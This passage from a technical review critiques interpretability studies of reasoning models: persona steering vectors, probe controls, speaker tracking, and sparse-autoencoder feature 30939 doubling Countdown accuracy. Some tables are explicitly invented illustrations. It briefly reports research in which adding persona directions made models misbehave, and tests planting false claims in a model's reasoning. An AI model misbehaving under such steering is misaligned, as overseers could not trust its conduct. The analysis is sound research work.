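Each of the eight roles is a character based on one of the episode labels that Li and colleagues had used to describe what a solver is doing. The roles, with the original labels in parentheses, are "interpreter" (reading), "analyst" (analysing), "planner" (planning), "solver" (implementing), "explorer" (exploring), "verifier" (verifying), "monitor" (monitoring) and "arbiter" (stating the answer).

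Herrmann and colleagues tested one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and three reasoning models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The average curves have a sensible shape. The interpreter direction is strongest at the start and the arbiter direction at the end, with explorer and solver prominent in between. Their main results were:

| Model | Effective rank (at most 8) | Agreement with text labels | Agreement from label frequency alone | Accuracy, unsteered → steered |
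|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3% → 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0% → 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4% → 48.8% |

The effective rank measures how many independent directions the eight vectors really cover. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along the $i$-th independent axis, then

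$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

If the variances are 4, 1 and 1 along three axes and zero along the rest, the result is 36/18 = 2, because one axis dominates. All four models scored well below 8, so the roles overlap heavily. Herrmann and colleagues can't say whether the overlap comes from how the models reason, from similar role descriptions, or from the prompt template that all eight vectors share.

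Solver and verifier, the closest equivalents of the hasty and careful voices in the Countdown trace, were among the most closely aligned pairs, with an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.75. Because the published measure ignores sign, the two vectors could point in similar or nearly opposite directions. If they are nearly opposite, activations could separate solving from verifying quite well, but along a single axis from one to the other, which would look more like an adjustable setting in one solver than like two solvers.

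To compare the curves with the text, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label each paragraph with one of the roles, then ranked the eight directions by how strongly each was present in that paragraph. A paragraph scores 1 if the direction matching its label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random rankings average 0.34. Using the same ranking for every paragraph, with the most common labels first, scores much higher. The directions beat that baseline in only two models, in one of them by just 0.01.

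The comparison puts the directions at a slight disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues rescaled the projections so that every role had the same average and spread, which removes any information about which roles are common, the only information the frequency baseline uses. A better test would measure whether the projections and frequencies together predict roles better than the frequencies alone. But the two wins may also be partly due to position. Guessing "interpreter" for the opening paragraph and "arbiter" for the last will often be right, and the study has no baseline that uses position alone.

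In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the explorer direction stayed active even though the model almost never wrote an exploring paragraph. The model might explore without writing it down, or the direction might not be specific to exploring. The second explanation seems more likely because the agreement score was barely above random.

The researchers also used the curves to predict whether an answer was right, and compared them with curves from eight random directions. The persona directions did not clearly do better. This is not very surprising, because a few random projections preserve much of the layout of a high-dimensional space, so almost any eight directions summarize the activations fairly well. But the researchers drew only one set of random directions, and drawing a hundred would have shown how much such scores vary by chance.

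Herrmann and colleagues argue that the persona directions are at least interpretable. In the distilled Qwen model, the best predictor was the monitor direction at the last token, and if it was still strong there, the answer was probably wrong. But they capped generation at 3,072 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A trace that hits the cap may well stop while the model is still expressing doubt and before it gives an answer, which would produce the same correlation. It is also risky to read much into a direction's name when unnamed directions predict about as well and the best predictors differed from model to model.

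### Steering the roles

They then used the predictions to intervene on the models. For each model, they took the five most predictive pairs of role and paragraph, such as "planner in paragraph 19", and added or subtracted the matching direction while the model wrote that paragraph. In one example, adding the arbiter direction in the fourth paragraph made the model commit to a solution and stop.

The gains in three models are small. With 504 questions per model, Qwen's gain of 0.8 points is about four questions, the distilled model's gain is about 11 and Nemotron's is about 22. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent samples, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points. It is probably lower because both runs used the same questions, but Herrmann and colleagues report no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. Phi-4-reasoning's loss of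 14.5 points, about 73 questions, is far too large to be chance.

The loss may have little to do with personas. The researchers chose the layer and strength of the steering in an earlier phase with four personas, and only one of those, the solver, is among the final eight. For Phi-4-reasoning, they chose the greatest strength they tried. Steering strongly enough in any direction will disrupt a network. The study compares steered responses only with unsteered ones, not with responses steered in random directions, so we can't attribute either the gains or the loss to the personas.

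The researchers also acknowledge that nobody checked the automatic labels against human ones, and that all the questions were multiple-choice and in English. Better-made directions would probably improve some of these numbers, but it is hard to see how directions defined by activities could distinguish a group from one person switching between activities.

### Controls for a probe

The simplest probe is the direction between two average activations. Researchers can also train a classifier on labelled activations, which usually scores higher but can score well for the wrong reason in more ways.

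A probe can score well by memorising words, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but their selectivity, the gap between real and control scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

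The same danger exists in traces, where many of the checker's turns open with "Wait." Researchers could assign a random voice to each opening word and measure how well the probe learns the assignment.

Probes for voices also need a control for position, because planning tends to come early in a trace and checking late. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a good example. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position, so that these probes could use only position. The real probes were more likely than the controls to rank a random success above a random failure, with the probability higher by an average of 0.284 in one model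 and 0.263 in another. A study of voices could similarly shuffle the voice labels among turns at the same point in different traces.

Control tasks are fallible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests had suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed to predict random labels.

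Another control is to run the same probe on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this with language models, drawing on a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. In the 2025 tests, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a well-known trained model, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, they could do so only in the middle layers.

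A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can recover the words from them. To test a voice probe, researchers could keep the model's trained word embeddings, randomise its layers, and run the same traces through the resulting network. That network can't check a sum, so if the probe identifies the checking voice almost as well there, it is picking up vocabulary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features, whose automatic explanations often scored about as well in random networks as in trained ones.

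The most useful control for voices is to train the probe on one wording and test it on another. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues did something close to this in *Many Are My Names* (2026), when they looked for features that distinguish an assistant's replies from roleplay and from storytelling. They kept a roleplay feature only if it still appeared when "You are" was changed to "You're" or "Respond as". For stories, they also removed the instruction and had the model continue an opening. About 60% of the features found only in stories still appeared under a new instruction, but not when the model continued an opening without one. Those features were related to starting a story, and without the extra test they would have looked like features of storytelling in general.

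Testing a probe on new examples of the same kind is not enough, as a failed probe from Anthropic shows. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a lasting record of what a character feels, even when the character hides it. They trained a classifier on dialogues that covered five situations and 15 possible emotions. On held-out dialogues, it identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. They concluded that the classifier had probably overfitted to quirks of the training data.

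### How models keep track of speakers

Kim and colleagues' voices are defined only by how a judge divided the text. Dialogues and stories have known speakers, so they are better for learning how a model represents a speaker.

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. This let them compute separate directions for, for example, the human's anger during the human's turn and during the assistant's turn. The direction for the human's anger while the human spoke was nearly the same as the direction for the assistant's anger while the assistant spoke. But the direction for the current speaker's anger was nearly at right angles to the direction for the other party's anger. Replacing the human and the assistant with generic characters gave the same pattern. The model seems to have general machinery for distinguishing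 the current speaker from the other party, whichever characters they are.

This suggests a fairly direct test of the voices in a trace. Where a hasty voice is confident and a careful one objects, researchers could measure confidence along both the present-speaker and other-speaker directions. If the network represents the voices as two speakers, the confidence should move from the present-speaker direction to the other-speaker direction when the objection begins. If it represents them as one person having second thoughts, the confidence should fade without moving to the other direction. Researchers would get the directions from ordinary dialogues, so they would not have to define the voices by their roles first. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions in a closed model, so researchers would still need to show that open reasoning models have similar directions for confidence.

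They also found that the emotion directions follow whichever emotion matters for the current text, rather than staying active the whole time a character is in the scene. When the text mentions a character again, that character's emotion reappears. A checking perspective could also be absent from the activations for long stretches and then be retrieved from earlier text, in which case a probe for a constant background signal would miss it.

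Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how such retrieval happens. In their stories, one character fills a container with beer, then another fills a second container with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. When asked what the second character believes is in the second container, the model answers coffee. A paired story introduces the same characters and containers in the opposite order, with new drinks, so the right answer becomes tea, the drink mentioned first.

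They then copied the activation at the last token of the question from the paired story into the original one. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying it after layer 56 made the model answer tea, so by that point the activation already held the answer. Copying it anywhere from layer 34 to 52 made the model answer beer, which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the activation holds a pointer to the drink mentioned first, and in the original story that drink is beer. Prakash and colleagues had predicted this strange wrong answer, which makes the result much stronger evidence than an accurate probe.

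Models can keep two characters' beliefs apart, at least in the 80 simple stories that Prakash and colleagues tested, all ones the model had answered correctly. An earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), found that many attention heads mainly encode what an all-knowing observer would believe, while a smaller group encodes both that and a character's belief. But the labels that Prakash and colleagues found record little more than which character came first and which came second, and a network can track what two characters believe without reasoning as either of them.

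The difference between writing a character and playing one also shows up in the activations. Danilov and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, reply as itself, as one of four personas (including an English teacher and a dog), and as the author of a story. At the three layers they examined, the assistant's replies shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the personas' replies, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The personas seem to be variations on the assistant, unlike the story characters. Researchers could check whether the voices in a reasoning trace resemble personas or story characters, though Gemma-3-4B is not a reasoning model.

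Other work on persona vectors concerns the character that dominates a whole conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona to one direction in a model's activations, along which the model can drift in certain kinds of conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding a persona direction made models misbehave and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour. It suggests that such directions act as early switches between lines of inference. If so, a persona can change how a model reasons, but that is not evidence that several personas take turns within one trace.

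A model also treats a claim differently depending on who seems to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit it. They then presented the same statement, byte for byte, as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. On generated logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the statement when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but did so 93% of the time when it appeared to come from a user.

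Part of this effect comes from repeating the claim as a separate item. In one model, putting the repeated claim in brackets or tags, without attributing it to a speaker, produced some of the increase. The score also counts only explicit rejections, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Two reasoning models gained much less. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected 77% of the false statements in its own reasoning. None of the relabellings improved on that significantly, although a test with 30 problems per condition could have missed a moderate gain. Perhaps reasoning models have learned to object to their own text without needing to treat it as someone else's.

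### A model with known perspectives

If a search for separate perspectives finds nothing, we need to know whether it would have found any that existed. We can check this by building a model that ought to contain them and searching it. A natural candidate is the method Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) proposed in *Latent Agents*, which trains a debate into a single model and then looks for directions specific to each agent.

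*AgentArk* (2026) also distils debates into one model, but a teacher model first extracts up to three correct and varied solutions from the logs of the agents that got the right answer. A student can learn several ways to solve a problem from these solutions without learning which agent proposed each one. A positive control should therefore train the student on whole debates, with each agent's turns marked, to encourage it to distinguish the agents.

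Even then, a direction for "agent A" might represent only a style. If agent A always checks sums and always writes in short sentences, a probe that detects short sentences will identify agent A perfectly. Researchers could separate the job from the style by training two models. In the first, agent A checks sums in short sentences and agent B rereads the rules in long ones. In the second, the agents swap styles but keep their jobs. Researchers would then train a probe to distinguish the agents using the first model's activations on its own debates, and test the probe while that model reads the second model's debates. If the probe labels the agent that checks sums as agent A, it has detected something about the job. If it labels the agent that writes in short sentences as agent A, it has detected a trained style, and the control is no use for finding perspectives.

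The student would also have to rely on both agents to solve the problem. A network trained on debates might instead learn to solve it in its early layers and then write out a debate that doesn't affect the answer. The deletion tests from the fourth section could rule this out before anyone looks for directions in the activations.

### Recognising a voice and then erasing it

A functional perspective should be recognisable in the activations wherever it recurs, and removing it should take away its contribution and little else. The deletion experiment provides two good candidates for this test: the "checker", which redoes sums, and the "reader", which rereads the rules. The judge that Kim and colleagues used could supply the labels, though these would include its errors.

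Researchers would train a probe on Countdown traces in their original wording, then test it on other puzzles and on traces reworded as monologue. They should take the activation just before a turn starts, when there is no text from that turn that could identify the voice. This is feasible in principle, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the colon before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply.

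Here are some invented accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Test material | Probe on activations | Same probe, randomised layers | Classifier using only preceding words and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, original wording | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| Timetable puzzles, original wording | 84% | 68% | 71% |
| Countdown, reworded | 80% | 57% | 59% |
| Timetable puzzles, reworded | 76% | 51% | 53% |

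The 93% in the top row is very weak evidence, because a classifier that doesn't use activations gets 90%. The 76% in the bottom row is more informative. With 400 turns, its 95% interval is roughly 72% to 80%, far above both controls, so the trained network would contain something that recurs across puzzles and wordings.

The probe could still be detecting the activity rather than the voice. To find out, researchers would collect turns in which one voice does another's usual job, such as those where the reader redoes a sum. If the probe assigns most of these turns to the checker, it is detecting sums. If it assigns them to the reader, it is detecting something that stays with the voice when the job changes, which none of the studies above has shown for a reasoning trace.

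A probe detects information that the network contains, whether or not the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a remedy called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. With a single direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, the removal is

$$a' = a - \langle a, \hat{v} \rangle\, \hat{v}$$

In the toy example, $\hat{v}$ is (0.6, 0.8), and erasing it turns the activation (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component left along $\hat{v}$.

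If the voices do separate work, erasing their directions should produce the same double dissociation between sum errors and rule errors as deleting their turns. For comparison, researchers should erase other directions along which the activations vary just as much. A random direction usually carries so little of the variation that removing it does nothing, so any real direction would look important by comparison.

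Overlap between the directions would spoil the experiment. If the checker's and reader's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.75, as the solver's and verifier's did in the polylogue study, erasing one would remove 0.75², or 56%, of the other's squared length. Both kinds of error would increase even if the two states did different jobs. Researchers could erase only the part of each direction that the other doesn't share, but then a weak effect might just mean that too little was left to erase.

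The network might also recover what researchers erase. The word "Wait" is still there for the attention heads to read, so the state may return at the next token, and researchers have to keep erasing it throughout the turn and at several layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that two parts of a network, like two sentences in a trace, can be redundant, so that disabling either one alone changes nothing. Researchers therefore need to erase the two voices' directions together as well as one at a time. If errors of both kinds get through only when both directions are erased, the checker and the reader are backups for each other, and it would be a mistake to count them as two perspectives.

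## Steering conversational features

Steering adds more of a direction to a model's activations to see what changes, whereas erasing the direction tests whether the model needs it. Kim and colleagues steered one direction associated with surprise in conversation, and a model's accuracy on Countdown puzzles doubled. This is the only experiment in their paper that changes a model's activations and measures the effect on its answers. The accuracy gain is large, but how the direction produced it is much less clear.

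### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers found the persona directions in the previous section by choosing a role and contrasting two sets of text. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without anyone choosing a role first, and people work out afterwards what each direction might mean. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the autoencoder as a set of probes without labels.

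The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder reads an activation $x$ and gives every feature $f$ a score $z_f$, with nearly all the scores at zero. The decoder holds one direction $d_f$ for each feature and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their scores:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

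The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each feature with a nonzero score, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from as few features as possible.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), $b$ is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because it is penalised for using one direction instead of two.

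To label a feature, researchers collect the passages where it scores highest and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. To steer with it, they add its decoder direction at some strength $s$:

$$h' = h + s\, d_f$$

With a strength of 10 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) becomes (8, 9). A negative strength subtracts the direction.

The label describes what the encoder responds to, but steering uses the decoder, so a feature's label may not predict its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a coefficient for choosing features with the measured effects of gentle steering. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting. Only steering can show whether a feature that fires on surprise also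 causes surprise.

### Choosing feature 30939

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* (2025), a page in a public catalogue of such features, credits the model's autoencoders to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Kim and colleagues used the one for layer 15, about halfway up the network, which has 32,768 features learned from general text.

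They took about 50 passages that strongly activated each feature and had a language model judge whether each passage was conversational. They kept features that usually fired within the first four tokens of a sentence and had more than half of their passages judged conversational. From these they picked feature 30939, which fires on words like "Oh!" and which another model summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". The judge rated 65.7% of its passages conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features. With 50 passages, the 95% interval is about 53% to 79%, so a good part of the feature's activity may be unrelated to conversation.

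The feature is also rare, firing on 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,250. Steering added it at every token, which put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

### Accuracy and behaviour

The model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles at each strength. It solved 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10. Kim and colleagues also tried strengths of 15 in both directions but dropped them because accuracy fell. An LLM judge then counted conversational and cognitive behaviours in the traces. These are the changes relative to no steering, in percentage points for accuracy and in instances per trace for the rest:

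| Measure | Strength −10 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 | +27.7 |
| Question answering | −0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shifts | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflicts of perspective | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| Setting subgoals | −0.17 | +0.62 |
| Working backwards | −0.35 | +0.81 |

The gain of 27.7 points on 1,024 puzzles is too large to be chance, but the loss at −10 might be due to chance, since the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of about 1.9 points if they were independent.

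The two columns fit poorly with the idea that debate between perspectives produced the gain. Subtracting the feature removed more conflicts than adding it created, and nearly as many perspective shifts. Yet adding it raised accuracy about eight times as much as subtracting it lowered accuracy. If debate had produced the gain, removing it should have lowered accuracy much more. One possible reply is that the puzzles the model already solved were easy and needed no debate. Verification matches the accuracy results better, because it rose much more at +10 than it fell at −10. However, the figures for verification and the other three cognitive behaviours aren't adjusted for trace length, unlike those for the conversational behaviours.

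The scoring could also affect the results. A language model marked an answer as correct if its value matched the target. The prompt allowed each number only once, but the stated scoring rule doesn't include a check for this. In the published examples at −10 and 0, the tested model used numbers that the puzzle didn't provide. Those two answers were wrong anyway, but a short program that checked both the value and the numbers would remove the doubt.

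### Random features and random directions

To test whether any push to the activations would have helped, Kim and colleagues steered 300 random features with above-average conversation ratios that tend to fire near the start of a sentence, and 300 random features with below-average ratios. They tested each feature on 16 random puzzles, steering at twice its highest observed activation. Feature 30939 raised accuracy much more than either group did. The conversational group scored 4.2 points higher than the other group (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8).

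This makes it unlikely that arbitrary steering would double accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the gain comes from conversation. The 4.2-point difference is between two groups of steered traces, so it could arise because features for unrelated subjects disrupt the arithmetic more often. Even if conversational features help, the typical one contributes a small fraction of what feature 30939 does, so most of that feature's gain must come from something more specific to it.

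The spread within each group doesn't help much either, because each feature was tested on only 16 puzzles. If steering a feature had no effect, the model would still solve nine or more of the 16 about 1.3% of the time, so in a group of 300 such features we would expect about four to do as well as feature 30939 by luck.

Steering also pushed the features by different amounts. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the decoder directions of 40 features in a related autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B range in length from 0.87 to 2.14, so the same strength can push one feature more than twice as far as another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature with many similar directions nearby can change behaviour at a much lower strength than an isolated one.

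Other researchers compare steering along a chosen direction with steering along random directions of equal length. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. Its average accuracy was 66.6% without steering, 68.3% with a direction for reasoning and 66.4% with a random one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used 50 random directions at its main steering strength, which gives an idea of how much their effects vary. Random directions match the steering strength exactly, but they are easy to outperform, as they are when researchers erase directions. Random features are harder to outperform. A good experiment would include both controls, but Kim and colleagues used only random features.

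Nobody appears to have published a replication of the result for feature 30939. The nearest supporting evidence is in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which selected features partly by the keywords they make more likely, then used them to steer models towards particular reasoning strategies. Steering with these features controlled the strategy 15% better on average than steering with ordinary vectors. The paper also reports effects beyond amplifying the keywords, so a feature chosen partly for its keywords can do more than produce them. However, a model can follow the intended strategy and still answer incorrectly.

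### Direct and indirect paths

Kim and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the effect of steering that passes through the four cognitive behaviours from the effect that does not. The indirect effect, through those behaviours, was 0.066 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.086), and the direct effect, which covers everything else, was 0.228 (0.183 to 0.273). The cognitive behaviours therefore account for about 22% of the total effect.

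The analysis doesn't include the conversational behaviours, so the direct path doesn't isolate the contribution of conversation itself. That path could include better exploration of possible solutions, which is how Kim and colleagues interpret it, but it could equally include longer traces, more attempts per puzzle, or checks that the judge missed.

Unlike in the earlier comparison between reasoning models and instruction-tuned ones, the experimenters chose which traces to steer, so the total effect is causal. The split into direct and indirect effects is still correlational, as it was in that comparison, because nobody controlled how often the model verified its work in a given trace.

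### Features labelled as personality and expertise

Kim and colleagues also tested whether steering activates more perspectives inside the network. A language model used short descriptions of the autoencoder's features to label 5,455 as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise. A trace steered at +10 activated about 316 more distinct personality features and 391 more expertise features than an unsteered trace, after adjustment for length and puzzle. Activity also spread more evenly across the features in each group.

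The personality and expertise labels are very broad. Together they cover almost two thirds of the dictionary, so nearly any change that activates more features will activate more of these. The remaining features would be a useful comparison. If they increased in the same proportion, the increase would not be specific to personality or expertise.

Some of the labels are evidently wrong. Feature 26139 appears in the table of personality features as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and in the table of expertise features, with identical activation figures, as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". Feature 14476 is about "emotional or sensational themes" in one table and about quantities and units in the other. The mathematical descriptions are far more plausible, because the traces are full of arithmetic. Yet Kim and colleagues' main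 text gives three examples of personality features that steering activated, and these are two of them.

The third example, feature 21065, responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. Like the judge's neuroticism scores, it may only reflect more uses of "Hmm" and "Wait" in the text. Adjusting for length can't correct for differences in wording.

The result may also have a mechanical cause. Kim and colleagues added the direction at layer 15 and measured the features there too, but they don't specify whether steering was still on during the measurement. If it was, the added direction could itself have activated any feature that resembles it, at every token. Running the finished traces through an unsteered copy of the model would avoid the problem.

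### What the controls leave open

| Rival explanation | Relevant control | Does it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Any push to the activations helps | 600 random features | Mostly |
| Steered traces are simply longer | Length adjustment for conversational behaviours and feature diversity | Not for accuracy |
| The feature prompts more attempts or checks, without a second perspective | Counts of cognitive behaviours | No |
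| "Personality" features respond to wording | None | No |
| The effect depends on distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | None | No |
| The effect is specific to Countdown | None | No |

Steering raises the success rate from 27.1% to 54.8%, and more attempts within a trace could easily explain a gain of that size. If a model made two independent attempts, each with a 27.1% chance of success, and recognised a correct answer when it reached one, it would succeed 47% of the time. With three attempts, it would succeed 61% of the time. Real attempts at the same puzzle aren't independent, so the model would probably need more than three to reach 54.8%, but a long trace has room for many.

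The published traces are consistent with this. The puzzle is to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model writes one short, textbook-style paragraph and gives an answer that doesn't equal 75. At +10, it starts with "Okay, so I have this problem" and tries combinations until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The printed trace is several hundred words long, even though Kim and colleagues cut a long stretch. It contains "Oh" once and "wait" nine times, mostly to introduce the next attempt or check. The trace uses "I" throughout, and it is hard to identify a second speaker.

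The opening words suggest a more specific explanation. The model learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1, whose traces sound like this. Von Recum and colleagues found that several distilled models lost accuracy when the opening of a trace was reworded in a textbook style. On this prompt, the unsteered model seems to have used that style on its own, and steering may simply have restored the style it learned to reason in. The conversational feature would then trigger long reasoning. Steering the same feature on a prompt that already produces long traces would test this explanation, because the gain should mostly disappear if it is right.

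Disruption is a less likely explanation, because steering feature 30939 doubled accuracy, which disruption alone would be unlikely to do. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active features in a different distilled DeepSeek model produced longer text with more signs of self-monitoring but less information. Disruption can therefore make a model sound more reflective without improving its reasoning.

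### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that autoencoders are prone to pick out words that accompany reasoning and miss the reasoning itself. The argument starts from the charge for using features. Suppose that reasoning text produces activations of the form

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

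where $v_1$ is a stable cue, such as the direction for "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. They analyse a common version of the charge, which is proportional to the size of each score. The best score for a direction with strength $x$ is then

$$z = \text{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

so the autoencoder shrinks every strength by $\lambda/2$ and drops anything smaller than that.

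For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 2, let $\lambda$ be 1, and spread the variable part over 100 directions. The cue and the variable part then have equal energy (squared length) on average. The autoencoder shrinks the cue's strength from 2 to 1.5. The variable part has a typical strength of 0.2 in each direction, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the autoencoder removes nearly all of it. By their theorem, at most 1.4% of the variable part's energy remains on average.

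Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation for experiments, and it depends on an assumption that may be false. If checking an answer corresponds to one stable direction, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". In the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied, a linear probe could detect whether the model had reached its target, so some parts of reasoning may well be that simple.

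Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each one, they compared feature activations on reasoning traces and ordinary web text, and took the 100 features with the largest difference. They then found the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into the ordinary text. This token injection significantly activated between 45% and 90% of the selected features, depending on the configuration. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Kim and colleagues steered, it activated 77% with one set of reasoning texts and 59% with the other.

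Those percentages include weak effects and are based on each feature's strongest response to any of several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main results, a handful of inserted words still increased the activation of between 23% and 66% of candidate reasoning features by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the strictest threshold.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 features that had passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that activates the feature to more than half its usual maximum, and a paraphrase of a reasoning trace that keeps the meaning but brings the feature below 5% of that maximum. It had up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features passed this second test.

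None of the 248 features passed, which raises the question of whether any feature could. The search for counterexamples is adversarial, and the same language model writes them and gives the final verdict. Paraphrasing might also remove some of the reasoning, as rewording seems to have removed doubts in von Recum and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could test whether a feature can pass by planting one in a model to track one step of reasoning and running the procedure on it. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests would not detect.

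They also steered three features in Gemma-3-12B, at twice the maximum activation, and describe the changes as minimal or negative. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature, to 20.2% with another and to 33.3% with the third, and only the last of these drops is minimal. None of the features raised accuracy on either benchmark. The results contrast sharply with those for feature 30939, but three features in a different model are weak evidence of what a fourth would do on Countdown.

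### Applying the tests to feature 30939

Ma and colleagues did not test feature 30939. They looked for features that separate reasoning from other text, whereas Kim and colleagues looked for features that fire in conversation. Ma and colleagues also used a different autoencoder for the distilled DeepSeek model, with 65,536 features for layer 19. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to feature 30939.

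Inserting "Oh!" into an encyclopedia article would very probably activate feature 30939, which would be consistent with Kim and colleagues' description of it as a discourse marker. A more informative token injection test would vary the word and the number of speakers separately, measuring the feature in monologues and in dialogues, each with and without "Oh!". If the feature activates equally on the word in both, it detects an interjection. If it activates mainly when one speaker responds to another, calling it "conversational" is better justified.

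Paraphrases that remove the marker but keep the surprise and both people could test the same point. For example, "Oh! So you knew all along" could become "I had no idea that you knew all along". If the feature stops activating on such rewrites, it responds to the marker rather than the exchange.

Neither test would explain the gain in accuracy, because a feature that detects only "Oh!" could still trigger useful reasoning when researchers add it. Explaining the gain would require more steering conditions, most importantly a direction for trying again without dialogue. To find this direction, researchers could take flat Countdown traces that stop after a failed attempt and continue each in two ways. One continuation would go straight to another attempt, such as "54 − 46 = 8", and the other would state an answer without another attempt. Neither would contain questions, interjections or words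 like "I" and "we". The direction would be the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations. Researchers would then have to confirm on separate puzzles that adding it produces more attempts but no more conversational markers.

They could also steer feature 30939 while banning "oh", "wait", "hmm" and similar words. Here are two invented sets of results, in percentages of 1,024 puzzles solved, with the same token limit throughout:

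| Condition | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 27 |
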